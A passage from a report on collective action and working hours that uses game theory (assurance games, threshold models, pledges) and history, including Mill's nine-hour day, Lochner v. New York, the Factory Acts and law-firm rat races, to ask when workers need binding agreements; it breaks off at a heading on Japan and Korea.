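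The economist Amartya Sen distinguished the isolation paradox from the assurance problem in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), a paper about how much a society should save. The isolation paradox is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In the assurance problem, which game theorists call an assurance game, each person prefers to do his part only if the others do theirs. These people don't need anyone to punish them, as long as they trust each other to act.

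### When leaving early costs a man his job

In the earlier figures, a man who left early alone would lose a tenth of his wages, but Mill also thought he might "not be employed at all". Suppose employers do dismiss him, and he then gets 4 units a day from odd jobs and poor relief. Suppose also that workers value the free hour at 1.5 units rather than 0.5.

| One worker's choice | If the others work ten hours | If the others work nine hours |
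|---|---|---|
| He works ten hours | 10 | 11.11 |
| He works nine hours | 4 | 11.5 |

If the others work ten hours, he should too, since 10 is better than 4. If they work nine, he should also work nine, since 11.5 is better than 11.11. A general ten-hour day and a general nine-hour day are therefore both equilibria, and everyone prefers the nine-hour day.

This result requires both changes. Without the threat of dismissal, a worker who valued the hour at 1.5 would get 10.5 by leaving alone, so everyone would go home. If he still valued the hour at 0.5, he would face a prisoner's dilemma again. The assurance game applies to workers who want the hour off more than the pay for it, but whose employers won't let one man take it alone. Such a refusal is plausible in a mill, where one engine may drive a whole floor of machines.

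How confident must a worker be before he leaves? Suppose he thinks that either everyone else will go home after nine hours, with probability p, or nobody will. On average he gets 11.5p + 4(1 − p) by leaving and 11.11p + 10(1 − p) by staying. Leaving is at least as good if

p ≥ 6/(6 + 0.39) = 0.94.

So a worker must be about 94 percent sure that the others will leave after nine hours before he does the same. He needs to be this sure because he loses 6 units if he leaves alone and gains only 0.39 by leaving with the others instead of staying behind. At even odds, he would average 7.75 units by leaving and 10.56 by staying, so he would stay. A trade could work ten hours a day for decades even though every man in it wanted nine and none would have cheated on a nine-hour agreement.

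A union fund that supported dismissed men could reduce how sure each man needed to be that the others would leave too. If the fund brought a dismissed man's income up to 8, he would need to be only 84 percent sure, and at 9.5 he would need to be 56 percent sure. If it guaranteed slightly more than 10, he could leave without any confidence in the others. The fund would never have to pay if all the men left and employers couldn't replace them all, but the men would have to believe beforehand that it could pay.

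A law could also start the change. Once workers expect each other to obey it, they go home after nine hours because they want to. If Parliament repealed the law a year later, each would still prefer the 11.5 they get by going home to the 11.11 they would get by staying. Even Mill's favourite outcome, in which most people work nine hours and the rest are free to work ten, could last. Suppose a fifth of the trade values the free hour at only 0.5 and stays late. If the hourly rate again rises in proportion to the share working nine hours, the other four fifths get 11.3 by going home and would get 10.89 by staying.

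A trade that needs a law to reach the nine-hour day might sensibly keep it afterward, even if the trade never has to use it. Workers may not need the law to stay at nine hours, but the 94 percent threshold still applies after the change. If repeal made a worker think there was a 10 percent chance that everybody else would go back to ten hours, he would go back first.

### Curves and hockey helmets

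In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) devised a way to graph such problems for any number of people. The horizontal axis shows how many of the others do their part. One curve shows a person's payoff if he does his part too, and a second shows his payoff if he doesn't.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoff curve for not complying is always above the curve for complying. Both curves rise to the right because everyone gains when more people comply. Schelling used k for the number of people complying when the lower curve reaches the payoff that people would get if nobody complied. This is the smallest group that gains by cooperating on its own, even if its members resent the free riders. In the original nine-hours example, k is half the trade.

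In an assurance game, the payoff curves for joining in and holding out cross. A person does better by holding out to the left of the crossing, where fewer others join in, and by joining in to the right of it. With the threat of dismissal, the curve for nine hours stays at 4 until so many men leave early that employers can't replace them, and then jumps above the other curve. The workers' only problem is getting enough men to leave early to pass that point.

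Schelling thought the important division was between improvements that sustain themselves once people reach them, or confidently expect them, and improvements that need coercion, an enforceable contract or something similar. He put the prisoner's dilemma in the second group but denied that it was special within that group. He also showed that the same curves can produce either game, depending on how many people there are. Suppose people want to do their part only once 500 others are doing theirs. A group of 400 may be in a prisoner's dilemma, while a group of 1,000 can reach a good equilibrium. The larger group does better because of its size, whereas Olson expected larger groups to do worse. This result requires that the number of people who comply matters, rather than their proportion.

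Schelling took his title from a 1969 *Newsweek* report, published after the hockey player Teddy Green suffered a serious head injury from a stick. Players gave several reasons for not wearing helmets. Bobby Hull, a star of the time, cited vanity. Many thought a helmet would make them less effective, and others feared ridicule. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. According to the Taipei Times (2005), players who never chose to wear helmets nearly always voted for a helmet rule when the ballot was secret.

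Schelling never said which payoff curves fitted the hockey helmet case, and the players' reasons for going without helmets could fit either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. If a helmet slows a player down, he gains an edge by going without one whatever the others do, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. If he is mainly afraid of looking timid, the fear should fade once most players wear helmets, which makes it an assurance game. Players in either game would vote for a helmet rule, so the vote doesn't show which game they were in.

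Schelling added that a rule can change what an action means. People may think a man who chooses to wear a helmet is a coward, but nobody thinks that of a baseball player whose league requires one at bat. Similarly, a mill hand who left early by choice might look lazy, but not if the law required everyone to leave then. The rule would then change how others saw him, which neither a penalty nor a guarantee would do by itself.

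### Who goes first

Workers in a real trade differ in how much they want the hour and how much they fear dismissal. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built his theory in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) on such differences. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before he will. Granovetter's main example was riots, but he also applied the idea to strikes, where he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

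He imagined 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1 and will join once one other person is rioting, and so on up to 99. The first man breaks a window, the second joins him, the two of them bring in the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting. But if someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, nobody joins the first man. The two crowds differ by only one person, but the second produces one rioter instead of 100.

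To work out how many people in a crowd will join, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or less, and r(t) the share who have joined by time t. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when r no longer changes. When Granovetter gave 100 people thresholds in a bell curve with an average of 25, no more than about six joined if the standard deviation was below about 12.2, but nearly everyone joined if it was slightly higher. He admitted that there was no obvious sociological explanation for the jump.

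For Mill's workers, this means that a failure to act is poor evidence that they don't want to. It also means that one or two people can determine whether the group acts, and that the outcome can depend on who knows whom. In one of Granovetter's examples, a man in a crowd of 100 will join in only when half the crowd has. So far 48 have, including 15 of his 20 friends. If he counts each friend twice, the total is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and he joins. An organizer might therefore do better to persuade a few men in the same circle of friends than the same number scattered through the trade.

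The model is less encouraging when applied to a mill. In the simple version, nobody who has joined ever drops out, so the early rioters stay in the square for others to see. The first man to leave a mill after nine hours might lose his job within the week, and his example would then frighten the second man more than encourage him. Where employers can fire workers one at a time, workers need to act together.

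### Pledges

If workers don't know how many others want the shorter day, a show of hands may be enough. Schelling thought communication alone could solve some of these problems, because nobody has a reason to make the wrong choice once everyone expects the right one. Inspection can also provide information. For example, a man may want to carry a gun only if others do, but he can't tell whether they do when guns are concealed. Schelling remarked that reliable checks for weapons could help even if nobody could ban guns.

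A single public pledge achieves much less. After seeing Green's injury, the player Don Awrey announced that he would wear a helmet from then on and didn't care what anybody said. Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston knew Awrey didn't wear one.

A conditional commitment avoids the danger of going first, because it binds nobody until enough people have signed. Suppose a trade has 1,000 workers and employers could replace at most 400 of them. The workers circulate a pledge to leave after nine hours, which takes effect when 600 have signed. Someone they trust keeps the list secret until then, so that employers can't dismiss the early signers. If only 300 sign, everyone keeps working ten hours and nobody loses anything. If 600 sign, those who leave after nine hours get 11.1 and those who stay get 10.67, so the other 400 will want to leave too.

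Olson's objection, that each man could leave the signing to others, holds in a prisoner's dilemma. If the free hour is worth 0.5 and 600 men are bound to nine hours, the signers get 10.1 and the holdouts get 10.67. In the assurance game, a man gains nothing by holding out. He may be too lazy to sign, but he has no reason to refuse, so a friend who brings the agreement to his house can probably get him to sign.

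The pledge needs a threshold high enough that employers cannot dismiss everyone who keeps it, as they could if it took effect at 300 workers. But if it required all 1,000, one worker could block it by refusing to join.

Workers also have a reason to doubt one another's signatures. A worker who is too nervous to leave still gains if the others do, because his pay rises from 10 to 11.11, so he might sign to encourage them and then stay late. The others know this, and they need to be 94 percent sure that the rest will leave before they leave themselves. They could ask each signer for a deposit of 2 units, which he forfeits if the pledge takes effect and he stays late. Nobody would then gain by signing falsely, and the confidence that a signer needs would fall to about 63 percent. But a deposit is a penalty, even if it is mild and people choose it for themselves. The same doubt applies to conditional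 pledges between AI companies.

### Whether a union can change what its members want

All these calculations take the value of the free hour as given. The German social scientists Claus Offe and Helmut Wiesenthal objected to this kind of assumption in *Two Logics of Collective Action* (1980). They accepted that free riding was a problem but argued that it affects workers and employers differently. A firm can compare most of its options in money. Workers care about pay, hours, safety and security, which don't add up to a single figure, and they often have to find out what they want by arguing about it with each other. They also have fewer resources than employers, and organizing takes a larger share of what they have. Offe and Wiesenthal thought that unions could overcome these disadvantages only by building a shared identity, so that members stopped weighing the sacrifice of taking part as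 isolated individuals would.

Take the payoffs in the first table, and suppose a worker's union teaches him to take some pride in standing by his workmates. He values this at 0.7 a day, but only when they stand by him too. If they keep the agreement, keeping it is now worth 11.2 to him and breaking it is worth 11.11. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, with no change in his wages or the law. A theorist who took the original payoffs as fixed would have recommended a fine for breaking the agreement.

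Olson's book came out fifteen years earlier, but its evidence on taxes and closed shops is a good reply because neither states nor craft unions relied on loyalty alone. A union also has to exist before it can change anyone's mind, and the people who do the early persuading make sacrifices that benefit everyone.

Loyalty can still help a union even if some workers don't feel it. If most workers in the trade are loyal, the union has fewer people to compel, and its members may vote for compulsion because they resent the rest. A more serious problem with Offe and Wiesenthal's argument is that it can explain any case of cooperation by saying that the union changed what workers wanted. Testing that claim would require measuring what workers wanted separately from what they did.

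### Telling the two games apart

Whether workers need assurance or force depends on what each would do if he were certain that everyone else would do their part. He would break the agreement in a prisoner's dilemma but keep it in an assurance game. Asking workers may not settle the question, because people like to describe themselves as willing to do their share.

A better test is how evasion changes as compliance spreads. In an assurance game, evasion should dwindle once nearly everyone goes home on time, and workers should keep to the nine-hour day even if inspections lapse, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma, evasion should return when the inspectors leave.

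Repeated dealings can make this test less conclusive. Workers with the original payoffs could again threaten to go back to ten hours for good after a single breach. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, a worker whose fellows keep the agreement then gets a total worth 105 by keeping it too and 101.11 by breaking it. If the others all work ten hours, starting with nine lowers his total by only 0.5, all on the first day. He is effectively in an assurance game, and needs to be only about 11 percent sure that the others will keep the agreement before he tries it. The agreement could survive without inspectors here as well, though workers would still be tempted to cheat.

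The difference would show when a worker could stay late unseen, or was in his last week before leaving the trade. A man who keeps the agreement only because a breach would end it would then stay late, while a man who values the hour at 1.5 would still go home.

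## The case against binding agreements

Critics of binding agreements question the assumption, made so far in this report, that an agreement is a success if members keep to it. They argue that some members may not want what the agreement brings, that employers may already offer it to anyone willing to pay for it, and that the members' gain may be someone else's loss.

### Workers who want the tenth hour

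A New York law of the 1890s limited bakery employees to ten hours a day and sixty hours a week. A court fined Lochner, who owned a bakery in Utica, $50 for his second offence after he let an employee work longer. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four.

Justice Rufus Peckham wrote for the majority that the Constitution protects the right to buy and sell labour. Under the law, no employee could be "required or permitted" to work past the limit, so even a baker who wanted the extra money had to stop. Peckham accepted that a state could limit hours to protect health, as Utah had done for miners, but he didn't think baking was unhealthy enough. If it were, he said, a legislature could also limit the hours of bank clerks who worked in dark offices. He saw no other reason to interfere, since nobody claimed that bakers were less intelligent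 than other workers or less able to look after themselves.

That last point doesn't rebut Mill, who assumed that workers understood their own interests but couldn't act on them separately. Peckham's point about the extra money is a stronger objection, but it applies to two kinds of worker, and only one kind has much reason to complain.

In the original nine-hours example, a day's pay stays at 10 when everyone works nine hours. Nobody in the trade is then worse off, even if he puts no value on the free hour. He might prefer to work ten hours and get 11.11, but he can get that only if the others give up their tenth hour. If a day's pay instead falls to 9.7, a worker who values the free hour at 0.5 still gains, because his pay and free hour are together worth 10.2. But a man with a large family to feed might value the hour at only 0.1, which brings his total to 9.8 and leaves him 0.2 a day worse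 off. Mill's defence that the law gives effect to the workers' own judgment therefore holds for the first man but not for the second, who would rather keep the ten-hour day.

The liberty argument therefore holds only if a fair number of workers are worse off under the law than under the old arrangement, and not just worse off than they would be as free riders. Watching people at work won't identify these workers, since both men would stay for the tenth hour if they could. A secret ballot might, because the first man would vote for the law and the second against it.

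In *Thornton on Labour and Its Claims*, an 1869 book review in the Fortnightly Review, Mill wrote that union members could fairly show disapproval of workers who took the benefits of a strike without making the sacrifices, as long as they didn't threaten those workers or their property.

A binding agreement could charge for overtime instead of banning it, which would be fairer to the second man than outvoting him. If the hourly rate rises in proportion to the share of workers on nine hours, a man who works the tenth hour earns about 1.08 for it and costs his workmates a total of about 0.7. If he had to pay them that 0.7, the second man would still want to work the hour and would end up with 10.08, slightly more than he had before the law. The man who values the free hour at 0.5 would go home. Somebody would have to collect the charge, however.

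Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting in Lochner, cited evidence that flour dust inflamed bakers' lungs and that most bakers died between forty and fifty. He thought courts should leave a law alone unless it plainly exceeded the state's powers. He also suggested that bakers might not have bargained as equals with their employers, and might have accepted long hours because they needed the work. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who also dissented, objected that a constitution "is not intended to embody a particular economic theory", and pointed out that laws on usury and Sunday trading also interfered with contracts. Harlan came closer to Mill, but neither justice argued that bakers might all want a shorter day and be unable to get it individually.

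In 1937, the Supreme Court upheld a minimum-wage law for women in West Coast Hotel v. Parrish. Teaching American History's *Lochner v. New York* describes that decision as effectively overruling Lochner, though according to Milestone Documents' *Dissent in Lochner v. New York*, the Court has never expressly overruled it. In 1941, the Court upheld the federal government's power to regulate wages and hours. These decisions settled that American governments may limit hours, but a worker who is worse off under the limit has the same complaint as before.

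### Whether employers already offer the right hours

Employers compete for workers, and they can do so with shorter hours as well as higher pay. Suppose each hour of a man's work is worth 1 unit to a mill, which pays him that much. A ten-hour mill then pays 10 a day and a nine-hour mill pays 9. If a worker values the free hour at 0.5, the nine-hour mill is worth 9.5 to him, and he will prefer the ten-hour mill. If he values it at 1.5, the nine-hour mill is worth 10.5 to him, and he will prefer that one. Its owner could even pay him 8.8, which would leave the worker with 10.3 and the owner with an extra 0.2. Other mills would have to copy him or lose their workers. By this reasoning, workers get a shorter day whenever they value it at more than the pay they give up, and those who work long hours do so because they prefer the money.

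The argument is strongest against the assurance game, where workers valued the hour at 1.5 but stayed late because they feared dismissal. A single mill-owner could solve their problem by closing an hour early, and he would make money by doing so.

It also makes the original example look worse. Workers there valued a free hour at 0.5, but employers paid 1 for that hour's work, so the work was presumably worth at least 1 to them. If total pay stays the same, a nine-hours law gives each worker 0.5 and takes at least 1 per worker from employers or their customers. The workers do have a collective action problem, but other people lose more from solving it than the workers gain.

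This assumes that employers compete, and Mill didn't think they did. In his review of a book by the economist William Thornton, he wrote that an isolated labourer could not hold out against one employer, let alone against "the tacit combination of employers", and so would usually get the lowest possible wage. He was building on Thornton's example of a boatman selling fish on the beach at Hastings. If the boatman starts high and lowers his price until somebody accepts, he may get 20 shillings from a buyer who would have paid only 18 if the bidding had started low. Both prices clear the market, so the result depends on who makes the offer, and with labour that is usually the employer.

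This explains low wages better than it explains long hours. If the last hour of the day earned an employer 1 and his men valued having it off at 1.5, he would gain by closing an hour early even if he had no rivals, because he could cut a day's pay by 1.2 and still leave them better off. A stronger reply is that employers may distrust workers who want short hours. If the laziest men are the keenest on short hours, the first mill to offer a nine-hour day will attract them, so no owner wants to go first. A law that covers every mill removes this risk. How serious the risk is depends partly on how many workers would give up pay for time, which surveys have tried to measure.

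### Whether a day's pay would hold

Much of Mill's case depends on workers earning as much in nine hours as they did in ten. The wages-fund doctrine, which most economists of his time accepted, gave a reason to expect this. It held that at any moment employers had set aside a fixed sum for wages, and that competition divided all of it among the workers. Average pay was therefore the fund divided by the number of workers, however long they worked, so a day's pay would stay the same if everyone went from ten hours to nine. This might not last, since a shorter day could reduce output and profits, and therefore the savings that add to the fund.

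The doctrine was also an argument against unions. If the fund was fixed, a union could raise its members' wages only by leaving less for other workers.

In 1869 Mill withdrew the doctrine, admitting that he had accepted it "along with the world in general". He argued that an employer pays wages and his household bills from the same funds, so if labour costs him more, he can save less or live more cheaply. The limit, in Mill's view, is the point at which higher wages would ruin the employer or make him give up the business. Mill concluded that economists had been wrong to deny that unions could raise wages.

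The review doesn't discuss hours, but the retraction affects the argument about them. Without a fixed fund, employers who get nine hours' work can pay for nine hours and keep the rest, but workers who bargain together might keep their full pay at the expense of profits. Pay no longer holds automatically and depends largely on bargaining power. Voting for a nine-hour day is therefore riskier, and a union is more useful to workers who want the shorter day.

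Opponents of shorter hours thought workers were mistaken about pay. A pamphlet from about 1840, in Fordham University's *In Defence of Laissez-Faire*, claims that mill hands supported a ten-hours bill because they had been persuaded that they would get the same wages as for twelve. At the same hourly rate, they would have lost a sixth of their income. Mill's distinction is less helpful in such a case, because a law can give effect to a judgment that rests on a mistake.

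### Agreements at other people's expense

The theory of collective action usually covers only the members' payoffs, but an agreement that benefits members can harm other people. When two burglars both keep quiet, they solve their prisoner's dilemma, but they also get out of jail sooner, which is worse for everyone else. When Olson's wheat farmers all agree to grow less, people pay more for bread. An agreement among sellers to sell less or charge more is a cartel, and workers who agree to a nine-hour day are agreeing to sell less labour. AI companies that agreed to slow down together could also be accused of forming a cartel.

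Mill accepted much of this argument. He thought a general rise in wages could come only out of profits. But if one trade wins a rise and its employers pass it on in higher prices, customers may have less to spend on other things, and workers in other trades may lose wages or jobs. Some unions also limited apprenticeships or refused to work with non-members, which kept poorer workers out of the trade. Mill said members who didn't care about this were making themselves "an oligarchy of manual labourers" at the expense of the rest.

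He defended such unions in two ways. First, he argued that separate unions might be a step towards a single union of all workers, which would leave no workers outside to bear the cost. Second, he argued that keeping unskilled workers out did them no lasting harm, because they would have so many children that their wages would sink again anyway. The second defence looks weak now, because British families later became smaller as wages rose. The first is better, but employers would still bear a cost even if all workers belonged to one union.

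Mill accepted that because workers were so numerous and so poor that he wanted their wages to go as high as they could without reducing the country's capital. On this view, 0.5 units might do more good for a mill hand than 1 unit does for a mill-owner. This is a reasonable moral judgment, but it is an argument for redistribution, and people who accept everything Mill said about the nine-hour day could still reject it. Mill did object to rules that made work inefficient on purpose, such as one that required men to carry bricks in a hod, no more than eight at a time. A shorter day also reduces output, but it at least gives workers some rest.

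### Who wanted the Factory Acts

Britain's Factory Acts limited the hours of children, and later of women, in textile mills. In *Factory Regulation* (1977), the economist Howard Marvel argued that large mill-owners wanted the 1833 Act to hurt their competitors. The usual explanation for the Acts is that working-class organizations and humanitarians campaigned for them. Jane Takes on History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) summarizes Marvel's case. Small mills often ran on water power, relied more on children, and needed long days to make up for time lost to drought and flood. Large mills mostly ran on steam and could manage with fewer children. Marvel also found that penalties under the Act fell disproportionately on small mills, although he wasn't certain whether this was because they had less influence or because they committed more offences.

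Water mills did employ a larger share of children than steam mills. Nardinelli (1980), in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, put the share in 1835 at about 14 percent in steam mills and 21 percent in water mills, using the smallest gap his sources suggested. But the *Factories Act 1833* made a concession for time lost through a shortage or excess of water, which would be odd if the law was meant to cripple water mills. Marvel's evidence shows that large owners had a motive to support the Act, but it doesn't show that Parliament would have rejected it without their support.

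Toms and Shepherd (2017), in *Accounting and social conflict*, give the owners a smaller role. They describe a popular movement for factory reform that succeeded because its aims suited some mill-owners. Owners used different spinning machines and so had different costs. Those who favoured reform could use figures from their own businesses to challenge what other owners told Parliament about lost profits. This account seems more plausible than Marvel's because it explains why the owners disagreed without treating the campaigners as a front for some of them.

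In 1984, the economists Gary Anderson and Robert Tollison argued that the Acts served adult male workers by restricting the women and children who competed with them. A resolution from the ten-hours campaign gives this some support. According to the Peel Web, a history site, it aimed to shorten adults' hours, and so create more jobs for adults, by limiting children's hours. But the men may have expected the whole mill to stop when the children went home. In that case they were seeking roughly what Mill's workers wanted, but without a law restricting grown men.

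It is also unclear how much competition the Acts removed. The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle reports that the share of textile workers under 13 fell from 13.4 percent in 1835 to 4.7 percent in 1838, but had risen to 10.4 percent by 1869. *Child labour in cotton factories during the Industrial Revolution* (You and Tertzakian, 2026) says that factories used children more intensively until at least the middle of the century, despite the Acts. If this is right, the men can't have gained much by keeping children out, even if they had hoped to.

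The bakery law had similar winners and losers. Annenberg Classroom notes that owners of small and medium-sized bakeries opposed it because long hours helped them compete with large baking factories. Many of the small bakeries belonged to Italian, French and Jewish immigrants, according to Teaching American History. A law can still be good for workers when large firms support it for selfish reasons, but their support is a reason to check who loses from it.

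### Who gains, who pays and who was asked

These objections suggest asking three things about any binding agreement: who gains, who loses, and whether those people were consulted. Mill's nine-hours law does well on these questions if daily pay does not fall and the workers voted for the law knowing that it could. Employers then bear most of the cost, and they would have to be persuaded or outvoted in Parliament. A union that keeps out apprentices does worse, because it consults only its members while much of the loss falls on people who have no vote. The bakery law is harder to judge because the opinions in Lochner, which discuss bakers' rights, health and intelligence, cite no evidence of how many bakers wanted the ten-hour limit.

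## Whether workers want shorter hours than they get

Mill supposed that workers generally wanted the nine-hour day. People who say that workers today want shorter hours may mean that workers want fewer hours for the same pay, would accept less pay in return, or want fewer hours only if others cut theirs too. The worker in the original nine-hours example would not give up an hour's pay for a free hour, but he would vote for a general nine-hour day that kept his pay at 10.

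A wish for shorter hours creates a collective action problem only if it depends on what others do. Almost everybody would like the same pay for less work, just as they would like a raise. A worker who would accept less pay can look for an employer who offers shorter hours in return. If no employer does, the result is what economists call a rat race, and it may arise because the first employer to offer short hours would attract the laziest workers, as the last section mentioned.

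### How a rat race works

Akerlof (1976), in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*, imagined a production line whose workers share a reward for their total output. Some are inclined to work hard and others aren't, but the employer can't tell them apart and pays them all the same, so the slower workers gain at the others' expense. The employer can prevent this by running the line uncomfortably fast. Everyone dislikes the speed, but the slower workers dislike it enough to leave. Those who stay no longer share their reward with slower workers, but they work faster than they would choose to.

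Employers have a collective action problem too. An employer who slowed his line alone would get all the slower workers. *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motives* (Rebitzer and Taylor 2010) points out that employers could all make more money if they slowed their lines together. If there were only a few slower workers, each firm would then get hardly any of them.

In *Rat Race Redux* (1996), Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor applied the idea to large law firms. Young lawyers, called associates, work for a salary until the firm either makes them partners or asks them to leave. In the model, partners share the firm's surplus equally, so a partner who works less still gets a full share. The partners therefore want to promote people who like long hours. They can see how long an associate works but not whether he likes it.

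Some invented numbers show how this leads to overwork. Suppose a partnership is worth 100 units. Long-hours lawyers are content to work 50 hours a week and lose 4 units for each hour beyond that. Short-hours lawyers are content with 40 hours and lose 5 units for each extra hour. If the firm promotes anyone who works 50 hours, short-hours lawyers will work ten extra hours, losing 50 units to gain 100. To deter them, the firm has to demand 60 hours, which would make them lose 100 units, as much as the partnership is worth. Long-hours lawyers still find 60 hours worthwhile, because they lose only 40 units. But they would have been 40 units better off if the partners had known which lawyers were content with long hours.

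If the partnership were worth 150, the firm would have to demand 70 hours to have the same effect. The long-hours lawyers would then lose 80 units through overwork and come out with 70, only 10 more than the 60 they had before, even though the prize would be worth 50 more.

No associate can cut his hours alone, because the partners would take him for a short-hours lawyer. A 50-hour limit on everyone would save each long-hours lawyer 40 units, but it would also let short-hours lawyers into the partnership. The long-hours lawyers would gain from the limit only if admitting them reduced the value of a partnership by less than 40 units.

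### The law-firm survey

Landers and colleagues looked for evidence of a rat race at two large law firms on the US East Coast. Most associates in their survey preferred shorter hours for correspondingly lower pay, but their willingness to cut their hours depended on how long the other associates worked. The rat-race model predicts this, because cutting hours makes an associate look uncommitted unless the others cut theirs too.

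The survey also covered promotion. According to Bleakley's *Observations* (1997), the partners said they cared most about the quality of an associate's work and next about willingness to work hard. But most partners knew little about most associates, and groups within a firm would campaign for their favourites, so partners looked for an objective measure. About a third of them considered hours a very important indicator of quality. Associates thought hours were the most important factor in promotion.

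The two sides' answers don't quite match. Associates may have overestimated how much hours counted, in which case the partners could have reduced some of the overwork by correcting them. Or partners may have judged willingness to work hard mainly by hours, without thinking of it that way. Rebitzer and Taylor favour the second explanation, since they report that partners used long hours as a sign of motivation when deciding whom to promote.

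Whether the associates needed only assurance that their colleagues would also work less, or an enforced limit on hours, depends on how partners used hours to decide promotions. If partners promoted whoever worked longest, each associate had a reason to stay later than his colleagues, however late they stayed, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If partners only rejected people who fell below the firm's norm, associates could all have gone home earlier once the norm fell. The survey answers fit the second case better, but associates may have overstated how willing they would be to leave earlier if their colleagues did.

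Two law firms are also a small sample, and few jobs offer a prize as large as a partnership. In *Agglomeration and Hours Worked* (2006), Rosenthal and Strange looked for the same pattern more widely, reasoning that professionals in big cities face more rivals. Young lawyers in big cities worked 50.32 hours a week, compared with 48.26 in smaller cities. The gap was small among middle-aged male lawyers, who presumably have less to prove, and non-professionals worked similar hours in both kinds of city. But the difference for young lawyers is only about two hours a week, and it may arise because ambitious young lawyers move to big cities.

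Rebitzer and Taylor also describe research by Dora Gicheva on people who had taken the admissions test for business school. Working longer hours when young went with faster wage growth later, but only among those who worked at least 48 hours a week. This supports the idea that very long hours help a career, although people who work them may also learn more or be more ambitious to begin with.

### How many would give up pay

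Surveys of lawyers give widely different estimates of how many would accept less pay for shorter hours. ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches* reported an online poll of 2,377 associates, which it described as unscientific. 84.2 percent said they would earn less in return for a lower requirement for billable hours, the hours a firm can charge to clients. Above the Law's *A Question for Biglaw Associates* (2007) added that most respondents would take a pay cut proportional to the cut in hours. Participation was voluntary, so the poll probably attracted people who were unhappy about their hours.

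In a later survey of more than 1,200 lawyers, described in ABA Journal's *Would millennial lawyers trade pay for better work-life balance?*, 23.1 percent said they would take less pay for a cut in billable hours, 25.8 percent for more time off, and 26.2 percent for a flexible schedule. Respondents could choose more than one option, so the share who would give up pay for at least one of the three could be anywhere from 26 to 75 percent, depending on how much the groups overlapped.

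Even the higher figure wouldn't show that lawyers have a collective action problem. In these surveys, lawyers answered questions about their own pay and hours, not about whether their answers depended on what their colleagues did. The surveys also don't show why firms don't offer the trade. Peter Zeughauser, a law firm consultant, told ABA Journal that firms make their profit on the additional hours. If he is right, a firm loses more than a tenth of its profit on an associate who works a tenth less, even if it cuts his salary by a tenth. The firm would then refuse shorter hours because they cost too much, and an agreement among the associates wouldn't change that.

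### Workers who want more hours

Many workers who are not lawyers seem to want more hours than they get. *Work Hours Mismatch* (Lachowska, Mas and colleagues, 2024) uses Washington State records of paid hours and earnings to infer workers' preferences from their voluntary moves between employers, rather than by asking them. If workers keep leaving one employer for another that pays the same hourly wage but offers longer hours, they probably want the longer hours.

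On average, people worked less than they would have liked. Their actual hours differed from their ideal hours by about 15 percent in either direction, or six hours in a 40-hour week. The average worker would have needed a 12 percent raise from his current employer to be as well off as with his ideal hours. Workers at low-wage employers were among the most constrained, as were those in shops, restaurants and hotels.

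Prime-age workers valued an hour of free time at only about 0.5 to 0.6 of their hourly wage, so someone earning $20 an hour would have worked another hour for $10 to $12. This is strong evidence against the idea that the typical worker would give up pay for time. The ratio was close to 1 only among people aged 56 to 60, who already worked about as much as they wanted.

But it is weaker evidence against Mill, because his argument doesn't require workers to prefer shorter hours at the going rate. The worker in the nine-hours example values a free hour at half his hourly pay, and anyone who studied his job moves would conclude that he wanted more work. A worker who values the hour at 0.55 of his hourly pay, the middle of the Washington range, still gains from a general nine-hour day if his daily pay stays above 9.45 times the old hourly rate. The hourly rate would therefore have to rise by more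 than 5 percent when everyone cut their hours by a tenth, and the Washington estimates don't show whether it would.

The averages also don't rule out a rat race among professionals. Lachowska and colleagues found that high-wage workers tended to work for employers that required long hours, even though these workers had no strong preference for long hours. We would expect this if they put up with the hours to get the jobs. But it also means that a single limit on hours could help high-wage workers such as lawyers while hurting lower-wage workers such as cooks.

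### When free time is worth more in company

The analysis so far assumes that a free hour is worth the same to a worker whether or not anyone else is free. In *Work and Leisure in the United States and Europe*, Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote (2005) argued that leisure is worth more when other people have it too, because friends can spend it together. They thought that union policies and labour regulation explained most of the difference between American and European working hours, and that shared leisure might have increased the effect of those policies.

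Shared leisure could give workers a common interest in a shorter day even if the hourly rate didn't rise. Suppose an hour of work always pays 1, and a free hour is worth 0.5 to a worker who takes it alone and 1.2 if everyone takes it. Working ten hours is worth 10 whatever the others do. Working nine is worth 9.5 if the others work ten, but 10.2 if they also work nine. This is an assurance game, and a worker will work nine hours if he is at least about 71 percent sure that everyone else will.

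In this example, job moves would again suggest that the worker wanted longer hours, because changing jobs doesn't change when his friends are free. Asking him whether he would take a pay cut for more time off wouldn't reveal how much he values shared time off either, unless the question said that others would get the time off too. The argument needs a fairly large effect. If the shared hour were worth only 0.9, a general nine-hour day would be worth 9.9, and the workers would be right to stay at ten. The difference in holidays between Europeans and Americans can't measure the value of a shared hour, since their laws, unions and taxes also differ.

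### Four-day weeks

Recent trials of the four-day week have mostly tested whether people like working less for the same pay. In *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being*, Fan, Schor and colleagues (2025) studied 2,896 employees of 141 organizations in six countries. The organizations first reorganized work to make it more efficient, then tried a shorter week for six months without cutting pay. Employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental and physical health. Employees at 12 comparison companies showed no such pattern.

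A comparison group makes the results more credible than those of a simple before-and-after survey. But the organizations volunteered for the trial instead of being assigned to it at random, so they may have been unusually well run or unusually able to save time. Their employees also never had to choose between time and money.

The trials may be evidence against needing a binding agreement. If a company can get its work done in four days, it can shorten the week without waiting for its competitors, and its employees don't need workers elsewhere to shorten theirs. Mill's problem arises at companies that can't finish their work in four days, and those are the least likely to volunteer for a trial.

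### Shorter hours by law in Japan and Korea

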